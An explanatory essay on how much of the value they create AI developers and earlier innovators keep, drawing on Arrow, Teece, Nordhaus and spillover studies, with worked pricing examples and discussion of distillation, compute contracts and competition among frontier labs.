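# How much of the value they create AI and internet firms keep, and what that means for competition in AI development

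## Creating value, capturing it and paying for the next model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them, charging individuals a monthly subscription and businesses according to how much they use. A new model costs a great deal to develop before it earns anything, and the developer has to recover that money from customers who can often switch to a rival. Internet firms faced a similar problem earlier with search engines, maps and social networks, which enormous numbers of people used without paying. In both industries, the benefit to users can be much larger than the firm's income.

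Economists define the *value created* by a product as what it is worth to its users minus what it costs to supply. Users keep the *consumer surplus*, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. The firm keeps the *value captured*, which is its profit before subtracting the fixed cost of development. The *capture rate* is value captured divided by value created. A higher price moves value from users to the firm without creating more of it.

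A *spillover* is a benefit of a firm's research that goes to others without a sale. For instance, a rival might read about a training method and save months of its own experiments, which strengthens the rival and earns the developer nothing. *Internalised resources* are the money, computing power and staff that a firm gains from making a product customers prefer and can use for its next project. They come from profit, new investment and researchers who want to join whoever is ahead.

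### An assistant at $20 a month

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $100 a month to each of a million users. Serving one user costs $10 a month, mostly for computing, and the firm charges $20. After costs, the assistant creates $90 of value per user per month, or $1.08 billion a year. The firm captures $120 million of it as profit and the users keep $960 million, so the capture rate is about 11%. If the next model costs $240 million to develop, a year's profit pays for half of it, even though the value the current product creates each year is four and a half times the development cost.

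The result depends heavily on the price. With the same million users throughout:

| Monthly price | Consumer surplus per year | Value captured per year | Capture rate | Part of a $240 million model that one year's profit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.08 billion | $0 | 0% | none |
| $12 | $1.056 billion | $24 million | 2% | a tenth |
| $20 | $960 million | $120 million | 11% | half |
| $30 | $840 million | $240 million | 22% | all |
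| $60 | $480 million | $600 million | 56% | two and a half times the cost |

A price cut from $20 to $12 looks moderate to the customer but eliminates four fifths of the profit. The firm cannot simply choose the bottom row, either, because competition limits its price. Suppose a competing model is worth $85 a month to the same users and sells at its serving cost of $10. Users gain $75 a month from the competitor, so they will pay at most $25 for the better assistant, which is worth $100 to them. That price covers the firm's own $10 serving cost plus the $15 by which its product beats the alternative. At $25 the firm earns $180 million, which is still too little. If the competitor fell behind and its model were worth only $40 a month, the firm could charge up to $70.

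Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, apply this reasoning to the AI industry. They expect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to limit what the leading developers can charge, and they conclude that most of the new value will go to users. "Willingness to pay is not the price," they write. Their conclusion holds only if the alternatives stay close behind the leaders, and the arithmetic above shows how much difference that makes.

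Users also value the assistant differently. If half of the million users value it at $150 and half at $50, the average is still $100, but raising the price from $50 to $60 drives half of them away and cuts annual profit from $480 million to $300 million. The increase also destroys value, because the users who leave would have gained more from the assistant than it cost to serve them.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model (one at or near the best capability available) has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If the firm has to release a new model every year and its cost rises at that pace, the $240 million model is followed by one that costs $576 million and then by one that costs about $1.38 billion. That is more than all the value the assistant creates in a year, so even a capture rate of 100% would not pay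 for it. The firm needs more users, or a product worth more to each of them, and it needs to keep a decent share of the added value.

### From a win to the next project

A better model improves its developer's chances in the next round of competition only once the firm has earned or raised money from it and spent that money on chips and researchers. People will pay for the model only if the firm can withhold it from those who don't, because it owns the servers, holds a patent or has a contract. Distributors and suppliers take part of the payment, and the state taxes what is left. The owners then have to leave the profit in the firm, and investors may add money because the model impressed them. Rivals' bids help set the prices the firm pays for chips and researchers.

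So a technical success brings a firm resources only to the extent that institutions such as property, patents, contracts, taxes and capital markets direct resources to it. The same success can strengthen a firm greatly in one market and hardly at all in another. A company with a patented drug can charge far more than the pill costs to make and spend the difference on its next compound. A generic drug maker may help just as many patients, but it sells close to cost because other manufacturers can produce the same pill. A free encyclopedia may be worth a great deal to its readers and receive only what donors give.

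Clear ownership of an asset is not enough for a firm to capture the value it creates. *Capital-Intensity, Value Creation, and Value Capture*, an essay in the newsletter Capital Gains, uses container shipping as an example. Containers made fortunes for East Asian manufacturers and American retailers, while shipowners faced rising capital needs and cyclical demand. Shipowners owned their ships outright, but competitors could order the same ships. If an owner with 2% of the market scrapped a ship to support freight rates, 98% of the benefit would go to other owners.

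How much sticks to an AI developer depends partly on who stands between it and the customer. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, separates two shares that are easy to run together. He writes the revenue of model providers as

R = S × c × s + R(other)

where S is what final customers spend on AI software and services, c is the fraction of that spending that reaches model providers, s is the fraction of the providers' receipts that goes to the firms in question (in his case OpenAI and Anthropic together), and R(other) is income from outside this pool, such as advertising. The assistant's users spend $240 million a year. If a reseller keeps a quarter, c is 0.75 and $180 million reaches the developer. Serving the users still costs $120 million, so profit falls by half, to $60 million, and the capture rate to under 6%. The users notice no difference.

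Contracts also affect how much of the value an AI provider keeps. Peterson gives the example of a model that helps develop a successful drug. For the same scientific contribution, the provider might earn only the ordinary fee for access to the model, or it might receive milestone payments, a royalty on sales or a return on an ownership stake. He also describes a real collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments in protein synthesis and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40% cut in the production cost for one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product derived from the work, and whether OpenAI gets a royalty depends on terms the companies have not published.

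Besides setting payment, these agreements affect whether AI developers can use customers' data to improve their models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute Google's win over Microsoft in search to a learning curve, in which more searches produced better results and better results brought more searches. A firm gets this benefit from use, whatever price it charges. They doubt that AI developers can repeat this with business customers, because the data that would improve a model for a particular job is on the customer's servers and the usual contract bars the developer from training on it. They say it may work for some uses, including coding.

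Parts of this argument appear in early writing on AI forecasting. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all others. The posts later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In a post of 16 November 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor outruns the rest. One was "cumulative advantage", the degree to which earlier wins help a firm to win again, though he suspected it was better broken into components. Others were leaks of information, legal barriers, antitrust policy and firms' dependence on each other's inputs, which passes some of a winner's gains to its suppliers. Yudkowsky commented that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it. Hanson's list does not combine these factors into a claim that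 institutions determine how much a firm gains by winning.

The same debate includes a case in which a technical success brought its inventors little. Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s, Hanson recounts, Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed, though its ideas later became important elsewhere. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, more than any one team can supply. Yudkowsky thought the team's inventions did too little to help it invent more, and compared them to low-interest bonds. Neither blamed a lack of patents or customers. On either account, more funding might not have been enough, so the case only partly supports the argument about resources.

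### Capture rate, total profit and investors' money

"Capturing value" can refer to at least three quantities for AI companies, which people often discuss as if they were one even though they can move in opposite directions.

A firm with a low capture rate can still pay for its next model if its product creates enough value. If the $12-a-month assistant, with its capture rate of 2%, had ten million users instead of one million, its profit would rise from $24 million to $240 million, enough for the next model, with no change in the capture rate. A niche product that keeps 80% of the $100 million in value it creates earns only a third as much. Total profit is therefore a better guide to who can afford the next model. The capture rate is more useful for seeing how much of a technology's benefit goes to its developer, and how much the developer would gain from more control over prices.

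If the firm with $120 million of profit needs $240 million, it can raise the other half by selling shares to outside investors. Investors who want 15% a year, the discount rate in Peterson's reference calculation, will expect their $120 million to be worth about $241 million after five years. The firm can build the model now, but its investors are counting on it to capture much more value later. In the same calculation, roughly three quarters of the value that would justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic comes from cash flows more than ten years away.

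In March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion in committed funding, a company valuation of $852 billion and revenue of about $2 billion a month, none of which is profit. Investors may also have reasons to fund a developer besides its future earnings. Peterson points out that some sell computing services to the companies they fund, so they may gain from those sales even if their shares disappoint.

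Investors can fund a firm through years in which it captures almost none of the value it creates. In 2008 Hanson described an extreme case, an imaginary company called UberTool that keeps its improved tools to itself, sells perhaps a few minor patents, and relies on venture capital until it can enter and dominate most industries. But investors can also fund rivals. Capital Gains argues that researchers who leave a large AI developer can raise money for a new company at valuations from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars, which makes it very hard for any one firm to dominate the market by accumulating capital. A firm with the winning model can therefore raise money even if its profit is thin, but the researchers who built that model can also raise money on its success if they leave.

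### Displacement and specialisation

The effect of a win on other firms depends on how customers divide. In *displacement*, the developer with a better model takes its rivals' customers across most uses. In *specialisation*, developers settle into different uses, customers or price levels. Hanson's list also includes this second case, as "niche density", where competitors that can each adapt to a different niche may all survive.

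Suppose two developers each serve half a million of the assistant's users at $20 a month, and each makes a profit of $60 million a year. One of them then releases a clearly better model. Under displacement, it gets all the users and makes $120 million a year, while its rival makes nothing. The gap would pay for half of a $240 million model, and if this happens with each new model, only one firm may be left developing them. At a price of $12 the users still all move, but the winner makes only $24 million. Sales are just as concentrated, but the winner is only slightly better able than its rival to pay for the next model, and a loser with patient investors can come back.

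If instead one developer serves programmers and the other serves lawyers, a better coding model takes no customers from the legal one, so both firms keep an income. Each may even be able to charge more, because the nearest alternative suits its customers less well. Firms in a market that looks evenly divided overall can therefore have considerable pricing power within their own niches.

The effect on the pace of development is less clear. When newer models displace older ones, a developer that pauses loses its income, so it is pushed to put everything into the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say AI developers are in this position, unable to "stop and harvest". They compare them with EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead and needed a rescue by 1980. A specialised developer can skip a round without losing most of its customers,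 so it has less reason to hurry, but it also has steadier profits to spend if it decides to.

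## What decides how much a firm keeps

In the example of the $100 assistant, a competing model worth $85 held the price at $25. Without that competitor, the firm could have charged up to $100. How much a firm keeps therefore depends a good deal on how easily others can learn what it knows and use it to build their own product.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information can be expensive to discover but costs very little to pass on, so anyone who buys a new method can reproduce it and undercut the inventor. Keeping the method secret avoids this, but it also shuts out other firms that might make better use of it. Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for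 it.

A patent lets an inventor reveal an idea and still charge for its use. Arrow thought no law could fully protect information, since using it productively reveals part of it and employees take what they know to their next employer. In his example, someone who discovers that a metal resists high heat might manage to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But another inventor who hears of the discovery and starts testing chemically related metals has also used the information, and a patent law that made such people pay would be impossibly complicated. Research that mainly guides other research is therefore the hardest kind to earn money from, and Arrow expected private firms to do too little of it.

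He did not think stopping all copying would be an improvement. Once the information exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, so anything that raises the inventor's reward also keeps some people from using the invention.

### When the imitator or the asset owner profits

Some inventors still get rich, while in other cases an imitator does. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, Teece attributes the difference to how well an innovator can protect its knowledge and who owns the other things needed to sell the product.

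*Appropriability* is how well law, secrecy and circumstances let an innovator keep the returns from an innovation. Teece calls it tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems, which anyone who has read it can apply. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without exposing the underlying technology. Appropriability also depends on whether the knowledge is written down, because a blueprint is easy to pass on, while unwritten skills usually have to be taught person to person.

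*Complementary assets* are what a firm needs to earn money from an innovation besides the innovation itself, such as factories, distribution or repair shops. A generic asset can serve many products, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory. If an asset is specialised, either it depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, and if it is cospecialised, each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for instance, needed its own repair facilities, which had no use without the engine.

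With tight protection, the innovator usually profits. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and could leave the refining to others. If the necessary assets are specialised, protection gives the innovator time to build or buy them. When protection is loose and the assets are generic, the advantage passes to whoever can produce most cheaply. Dow Chemical began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, and many small firms with lower costs quickly copied it. The owners of the assets do best when protection is loose but the assets are specialised. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate, so the companies with access to specialised marketing succeeded. Teece thought a company with a monopoly over such an asset could take all of the profit.

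Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead there. Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame EMI's downfall on the money it put back into staying ahead, while Teece blames the assets it lacked and its weak protection against copying. The scanner was so sophisticated that hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had service organisations and could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. New American rules on expensive hospital equipment also shrank the market. On Teece's account, spending less on research would not have saved EMI, but a partnership with a company such as Siemens might have.

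Partnerships are also risky, because a partner that supplies a critical asset may learn the technology and become a competitor. Anthropic describes a similar risk in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing and warns that major cloud providers also compete with it through their own models.

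### The price a leader can charge

Suppose buyers are all alike and would pay at most vA for the leader's product and vB for the next best one. Both firms have the same *marginal cost*, c, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, this is mostly the computing cost of one more answer. Buyers can switch freely, and either firm could serve all of them.

The competitor would rather cut its price to c than lose its customers. At that price a buyer gains vB − c. The leader, charging p, has to offer at least as much:

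vA − p ≥ vB − c, and therefore p ≤ c + (vA − vB)

The leader earns vA − vB on each unit, its advantage over the next best product. Its capture rate is (vA − vB)/(vA − c). If the two products are equally good, the price falls to marginal cost and neither firm earns anything to cover development costs, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. The formula holds only if the competitor's product is worth at least what it costs to supply. Otherwise the leader can charge the full vA.

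In the assistant example, the leader keeps $15 of the $90 it creates for each user every month, or 17%. Suppose both models improve, so that the leader's is worth $200 a month to a user and the competitor's $185. The leader then creates $190 per user but still earns $15, so its capture rate falls to 8%. When the competitor matches an improvement, users receive all of the added value. They also receive any cost saving that both firms make. If the cost of serving a user falls from $10 to $5 for both firms, the price drops from $25 to $20. If it falls only for the leader, the price stays at $25 and the leader's profit rises to $20 per user.

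Arrow found the same limit for inventions that reduce costs. Suppose competing manufacturers make a product for $10 and sell 4 million units a year at cost, and each dollar off the price would add another million. An inventor who can make it for $7 can charge manufacturers a royalty of up to $3 a unit, since they would return to the old process if the royalty were any higher. The inventor earns $12 million a year and buyers still pay $10. If the new process instead costs only $2, the inventor earns the most by charging a royalty of $6 rather than the maximum of $8. The price then falls to $8, sales rise to 6 million, and the inventor earns $36 million while buyers gain $10 million. The inventor therefore keeps the entire benefit of the modest improvement but only part of the benefit of the radical one. Arrow assumed that nobody could use the process without paying, which is doubtful given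 his own account of information.

He also showed that an existing monopolist has less to gain from inventing than an outsider does. In the same example, a firm with sole control of the old process would already earn $4 million a year. The $7 process would raise its profit to $12.25 million, a gain of $8.25 million, compared with $12 million for the outside inventor.

How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. A lead worth $15 a month to each of a million users brings in $15 million a month, so a model that cost $240 million to develop takes 16 months to pay off. If the competitor catches up steadily over a year, the leader collects only $90 million. A firm can hold its lead for longer by continuing to release better models. But if it is always four months ahead, the extra it can charge is what users will pay for four months of progress, and that has to cover the continuing cost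 of development.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in performance by four months. It also reports, from the prospectus, that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. That does not prove that rivals had caught up with the older models, since customers also switch from old Claude models to new ones.

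### Shortages, switching costs, networks and separate prices

The formula gives the leader so little because of its assumptions, and some of them fit AI poorly.

The leader's profit of $15 million a month assumes that either firm could serve everyone. If the competitor has enough computing power for only 400,000 of the million users, the other 600,000 can buy only from the leader, which can charge them the full $100 and earn $54 million a month. The competitor can also raise its price. As long as it stays below $49, the leader earns more from those 600,000 customers than it would by cutting its own price enough to win everybody. A shortage of computing power therefore raises the competitor's profits too. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyzes competition on price and research between AI model developers whose computing clusters are limited in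 this way.

Switching costs, by contrast, protect whichever firm already has the customer, even if its product is worse. If leaving a supplier costs a user $60 in time and trouble, and the user expects to need an assistant for a year, the leader can charge its existing customers $5 more a month, for a total of $30. But the competitor's customers face the same $60, so if they now pay $10, the leader has to drop its price to $20 to attract them. Firms that expect to lock customers in will also offer discounts to win them, which uses up part of the later profit.

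A product has *network effects* when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose $25 of the competing assistant's $85 value depends on other people using it. Someone who switches from the leader on their own gets only $60 of value, so the leader can charge up to $50. If all the users could agree to switch together, they would get the full $85, and the most the leader could charge would return to $25.

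The leader can also earn more if it can charge customers different prices. Suppose rivals charge $10 a month, each user costs the leader $10 a month to serve, and its advantage is worth an extra $40 a month to half of the million users and $5 to the rest. If it charges everyone $15, it makes a profit of $5 million a month. If it charges everyone $50, it loses the second group but makes $20 million. If it charges the first group $50 and the second $15, it makes $22.5 million. To do this, it needs to tell the groups apart and stop customers who pay less from reselling to those who pay more.

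### What protects an AI model

The developer of a closed model keeps its *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, on servers it controls. Customers see only the answers, so the firm can sell the product while hiding the technology, which is Teece's condition for secrecy. But weights are also entirely written-down knowledge. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that anyone can copy them in minutes, and argues that "value does not reside in models". The copying argument is decisive for open-weight models, but copying a closed model requires getting hold of its weights first, so the developer has to keep them secure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that foreign states or company insiders could steal its models and other intellectual property, and that spies might apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's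 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Scale protects the leaders as well. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up with the frontier even with almost unlimited resources. They also think a coalition of medium-sized countries could afford an open model one or two steps behind. If both points are right, scale keeps most rivals from matching the value of the leader's model (vA) but doesn't stop them from offering a decent alternative, whose value (vB) limits the price the leader can charge.

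Customer data can make a particular application hard to copy. *Going Headless?* (2026) lists proprietary data for adjusting a model, test sets built up over time and unwritten knowledge of a field as things that are hard to copy. A firm with these may profit without owning all the complementary assets. However, the customer or a specialised software company often has them, rather than the developer of the underlying model.

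A developer's secrets also leak through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. Secrecy is a poor defence because the developer has to show its model's answers to anyone who buys them. Distillation helps a follower spend less on development and catch up sooner, so the leader's advantage is smaller and doesn't last as long.

Contracts are the main legal barrier to using a model's answers to build a competing model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid their customers to do this. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who obtained the answers from a third party may not have. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, so it is a weak basis for claiming text that a model wrote. American trade-secret law allows a company to take apart a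 product it obtained fairly and learn from it, but not to obtain secrets by deception. It is therefore debatable whether that law allows a customer to build a competing model from answers it paid for under terms that forbade this use.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Both reports come from the accusers themselves. Even a strong legal claim is hard to enforce against a company in another country, so detecting and closing fraudulent accounts may work better than suing.

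Staff who leave take knowledge with them too, as Arrow expected. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain confidential information, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. Trade secrets are difficult to separate from what employees have learned on the job, because a researcher who remembers that an approach failed can save a new employer months without taking any files.

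Published research spreads knowledge without any breach of secrecy. Narayanan and Kapur observe in *Up the Stack* that the leading developers have adopted each major method, including larger models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), at almost the same time. It is hard to tell how much of this came from papers, from departing staff or from people reaching the same idea independently, but each has much the same effect on the price the leader can charge.

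### Model developers between customers and suppliers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that model developers face customers who can leave at once and suppliers with few competitors. Facebook users stay because their friends are there, but a company whose software sends questions to an AI model can switch to another developer by changing a setting. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, is short of capacity on the production process that AI chips need. AI chips made up 9% of that process's output in 2025, and a projection the two economists cite puts their share at 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

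Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that in most organisations a better model makes only a small difference. A tax authority, for example, can use existing models to search its files for fraud. The process is slow because officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. The newest model may score much higher on tests and still be worth little more to this customer, so vA − vB is small. They therefore expect most of the surplus to go to chip suppliers and to the organisations that use the models.

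*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) gives a related reason why value may go to those organisations. In work such as auditing or medicine, somebody has to review the output, keep the evidence and take responsibility. The paper treats the means of doing this as complementary assets. An adequate answer that somebody will take responsibility for may be worth more commercially than an excellent one that can't be defended.

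The prices that Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite don't fit easily with a low ceiling on what developers can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text developers bill for), with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. A customer who pays $25 when a similar service is available for $1.15 must think the difference is worth at least $23.85 per million tokens, unless switching is costly or the cheaper model needs many more tokens for the same job. MiniMax's model, which is open, may well hold down prices for simple work but have little effect on prices for difficult work. Figures from the developer platform Vercel, reported by Yeni Şafak, also suggest this. Open models processed 13% of Vercel's text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. But Vercel's customers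 may not be typical, and OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices between July and September.

Sources also disagree about how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI's four-month figure suggests a narrow gap. But a commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had co-written a proposal for a European public AI laboratory, argues that Chinese open models are falling further behind and that their developers overstate their results. The commenter cites a US government evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro as evidence.

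The chip shortage also complicates the argument. If computing power is scarce, developers cannot all serve everyone, and the price rises above the competitive level. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say the gains are going to TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips, but also that Nvidia and TSMC ration their output and charge far less than buyers would pay. If so, a buyer with a contract at the lower price keeps part of the gain. That buyer may be a cloud company that rents the chips out at a higher price, or a developer that signed early.

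Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary, and long contracts become a burden when it ends. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's binding commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion, probably because it includes contracts that Anthropic can still cancel or has only planned. A developer pays for rented servers even when they stand idle, so using them to produce one more answer adds very little cost. If several developers have idle servers, c falls for all of them and the price falls with it. The leader then has to cover the servers as well as the next model out of its margin of vA −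 vB. Something similar happened to owners of fibre-optic networks around 2000. Narayanan and Kapur recount that capacity had grown 186,000-fold in seven years and prices crashed.

On switching, Narayanan and Kapur agree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about plain access to a model. They think it comes unusually close to the Bertrand case, because the leading models are similar, public tests make this easy to see, and routing software sends each request to whichever developer the customer prefers. But they reject the assumption that developers will keep selling plain access. An assistant that has stored a company's documents, past conversations and working procedures is much harder to replace than the model inside it. They expect the effect to be strongest with AI "digital workers", which a company could find nearly impossible to remove once they have joined every team and accumulated knowledge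 nobody has written down.

Much of this is still only planned. Narayanan and Kapur themselves call OpenAI's store for customised chatbots unsuccessful, and expect experienced purchasing departments to insist on being able to move their data. Peterson cites reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. Network effects are weak so far. Most customers still refuse to let developers train on their data, but Narayanan and Kapur note that one willing company in each industry might be enough to start a learning curve like Google's.

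Charging according to results, as OpenAI's finance chief has proposed, would let a developer set different prices for different customers. But results are hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapur illustrate this with a fee for each customer complaint resolved. The business paying the fee can put several problems into one complaint, and the developer can close complaints without solving them. To price results well, a developer would need to know its customers' operations in detail.

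Developers are now trying to acquire that knowledge, along with the kind of service organisation that EMI lacked. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, according to Peterson. These engineers will build AI systems with customers. Anthropic will compete with firms that have had such assets for decades. Microsoft and Google can add an AI assistant to office software that a company already pays for, at no visible extra charge, and sell it through people the customer already knows.

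## How much past innovators kept

The best-known estimate, from the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, is that innovators in the United States have kept about 2% of what their innovations were worth. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits above the normal return on a firm's capital that the firm earns by innovating.

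### The 2% estimate

Nordhaus's model starts with an invention that makes something cheaper to produce. The innovator lowers its price by less than its costs have fallen and keeps a fraction α of the saving. Imitators then wear down this margin at a rate λ a year. If productivity grows at a rate h, new inventions add αh to the average margin m each year, and imitation takes away λm:

yearly change in m = αh − λm

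The extra profit margin settles at αh/λ, where α is the share of each gain that innovators keep, h is the rate of productivity growth, and λ is the rate at which innovators lose their share. If productivity grows at an ordinary rate, large extra profits would therefore mean that innovators keep a lot of each gain or keep it for a long time.

Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Productivity rose a great deal, but he found that little of the gain went to profits. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and judged that this share fell by about 20% a year. Together, these figures imply that innovators kept 2.2% of the gains overall. Their extra profit equaled only 0.19% a year of the replacement cost of the firms' capital.

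Suppose an invention saves $100 million a year from now on. With Nordhaus's numbers, the innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $750,000 in the eleventh, while buyers keep the rest. At a discount rate of 10%, the innovator's income is worth about $26 million today and the whole saving $1.1 billion, so the capture rate is 2.3%. Over the first five years, it is 4.9%. The estimate is low partly because it counts benefits that arrive long after imitators have caught up. Those benefits matter little to a firm that has to pay for its next product within a year or two.

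The decay rate affects the capture rate less than one might expect, though it looks like the least reliable of these numbers. If margins decayed by 10% a year, the same extra profits would imply that innovators kept 3.5% at first, and the capture rate in the example would be 1.8%. If margins decayed by 40% a year, innovators would have kept 14% at first, and the capture rate would be 2.8%.

The normal return on capital matters far more. Economists cannot observe it directly, and the capture rate in the formula rises in proportion to the extra profit above it. If the true normal return were one percentage point lower, the extra profit would be 1.19% of capital instead of 0.19%, and the capture rate would be about 14%.

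Nordhaus's denominator also includes a lot of American productivity growth that came from universities, public laboratories and ideas from abroad, which no firm could have charged for. But official statistics miss many improvements in quality, so the true benefit to users may be larger than he assumed.

Nordhaus's 2% figure also measures what innovators kept after research costs, but funding the next project depends on what they kept before those costs. The national accounts of the time treated research as a running cost, so profit was calculated after subtracting it. In the 1980s and 1990s, American companies spent more than 1% of GDP on their own research. With productivity growing at 1.3% a year, Nordhaus's formula puts the extra profit at just under half a percent of output. Adding the research spending back suggests that innovators may have kept several times 2% before development costs.

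A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators had kept only a tiny fraction of the value they created. But even an industry average combines a few great successes with many failures. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions by companies and universities. The most profitable tenth brought in 48% to 93% of total returns, depending on the data set. An average of 2% could therefore include some firms that keep half of the value they create and many others that lose money.

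### Research that helps some firms and hurts others

A firm's research can help or hurt other firms. Suppose a maker of hospital scanners finds a better way to process images. A maker of airport scanners can learn from this without losing sales, because it has different customers. A competing maker of hospital scanners that uses another technology learns little and loses sales. Economists who measure only the combined effect will underestimate the spillover, because the competitor's losses offset some of the gains.

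Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close American firms were in technology and in the market. For technology, they compared the fields in which firms held patents, and for the market, the industries in which firms made their sales. Each measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an identical mix. For each firm, they added up all other firms' accumulated research spending twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness in the market. They could then estimate how each total affected the firm's productivity, patents, market value and research.

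A boom in one field could raise research and productivity at all the firms in it, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. When a state makes research cheaper, firms with laboratories there do more of it, whatever their field's prospects. They concluded that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

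Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated an earlier analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimated that an extra dollar of research produces 58 cents of output a year for society, while the firm gets 14 cents. The original estimates were 55 and 21 cents.

The calculation is short. The median firm's yearly sales are 2.345 times its accumulated research spending. If the firm has done 1% more research, its own output is 0.015% higher. If firms with similar technology have done 1% more, its output is 0.231% higher. The returns are then:

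social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 0.136

A firm's market value falls by 0.086% when its competitors do 1% more research. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss comes from lost output, and count that half as a gain for the firm doing the research. Of the firm's 14 cents, therefore, only about 3.5 cents is additional output and 10 cents is business taken from competitors. A firm can have good reason to spend on research even if it captures almost none of the new value, because it also captures value its rivals used to earn.

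The private return is about a quarter of the social return, compared with Nordhaus's 2%, but the two figures measure different things. Nordhaus subtracted a normal return on capital, while Bloom and his co-authors did not. If a normal return were 10%, for example, subtracting it would leave the firm with 3.6 cents of a remaining 47.7, or 7.5%. Bloom and his co-authors also counted the effect on output, which leaves out benefits to users that don't appear in sales figures, and they measured the effect of a little more research rather than the value of all innovation.

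The working-paper version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), reports that the ratio of social to private returns rose from three to four. The increase came from a lower estimate of how much research raises a firm's own output, in a new sample that included many smaller companies, so it is weak evidence of a change over time. The paper puts the social return at about 63% in 1985 and 60% in 2015.

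All these figures assume that firms are identical in size and in their links to others. When the economists used the tax credits to isolate cause and effect, the estimated benefit of neighbours' research to a firm's market value fell by two thirds. The effect on productivity, which the social return depends on, persisted. The sample covers only listed companies with patents, so it leaves out most start-ups and many software firms.

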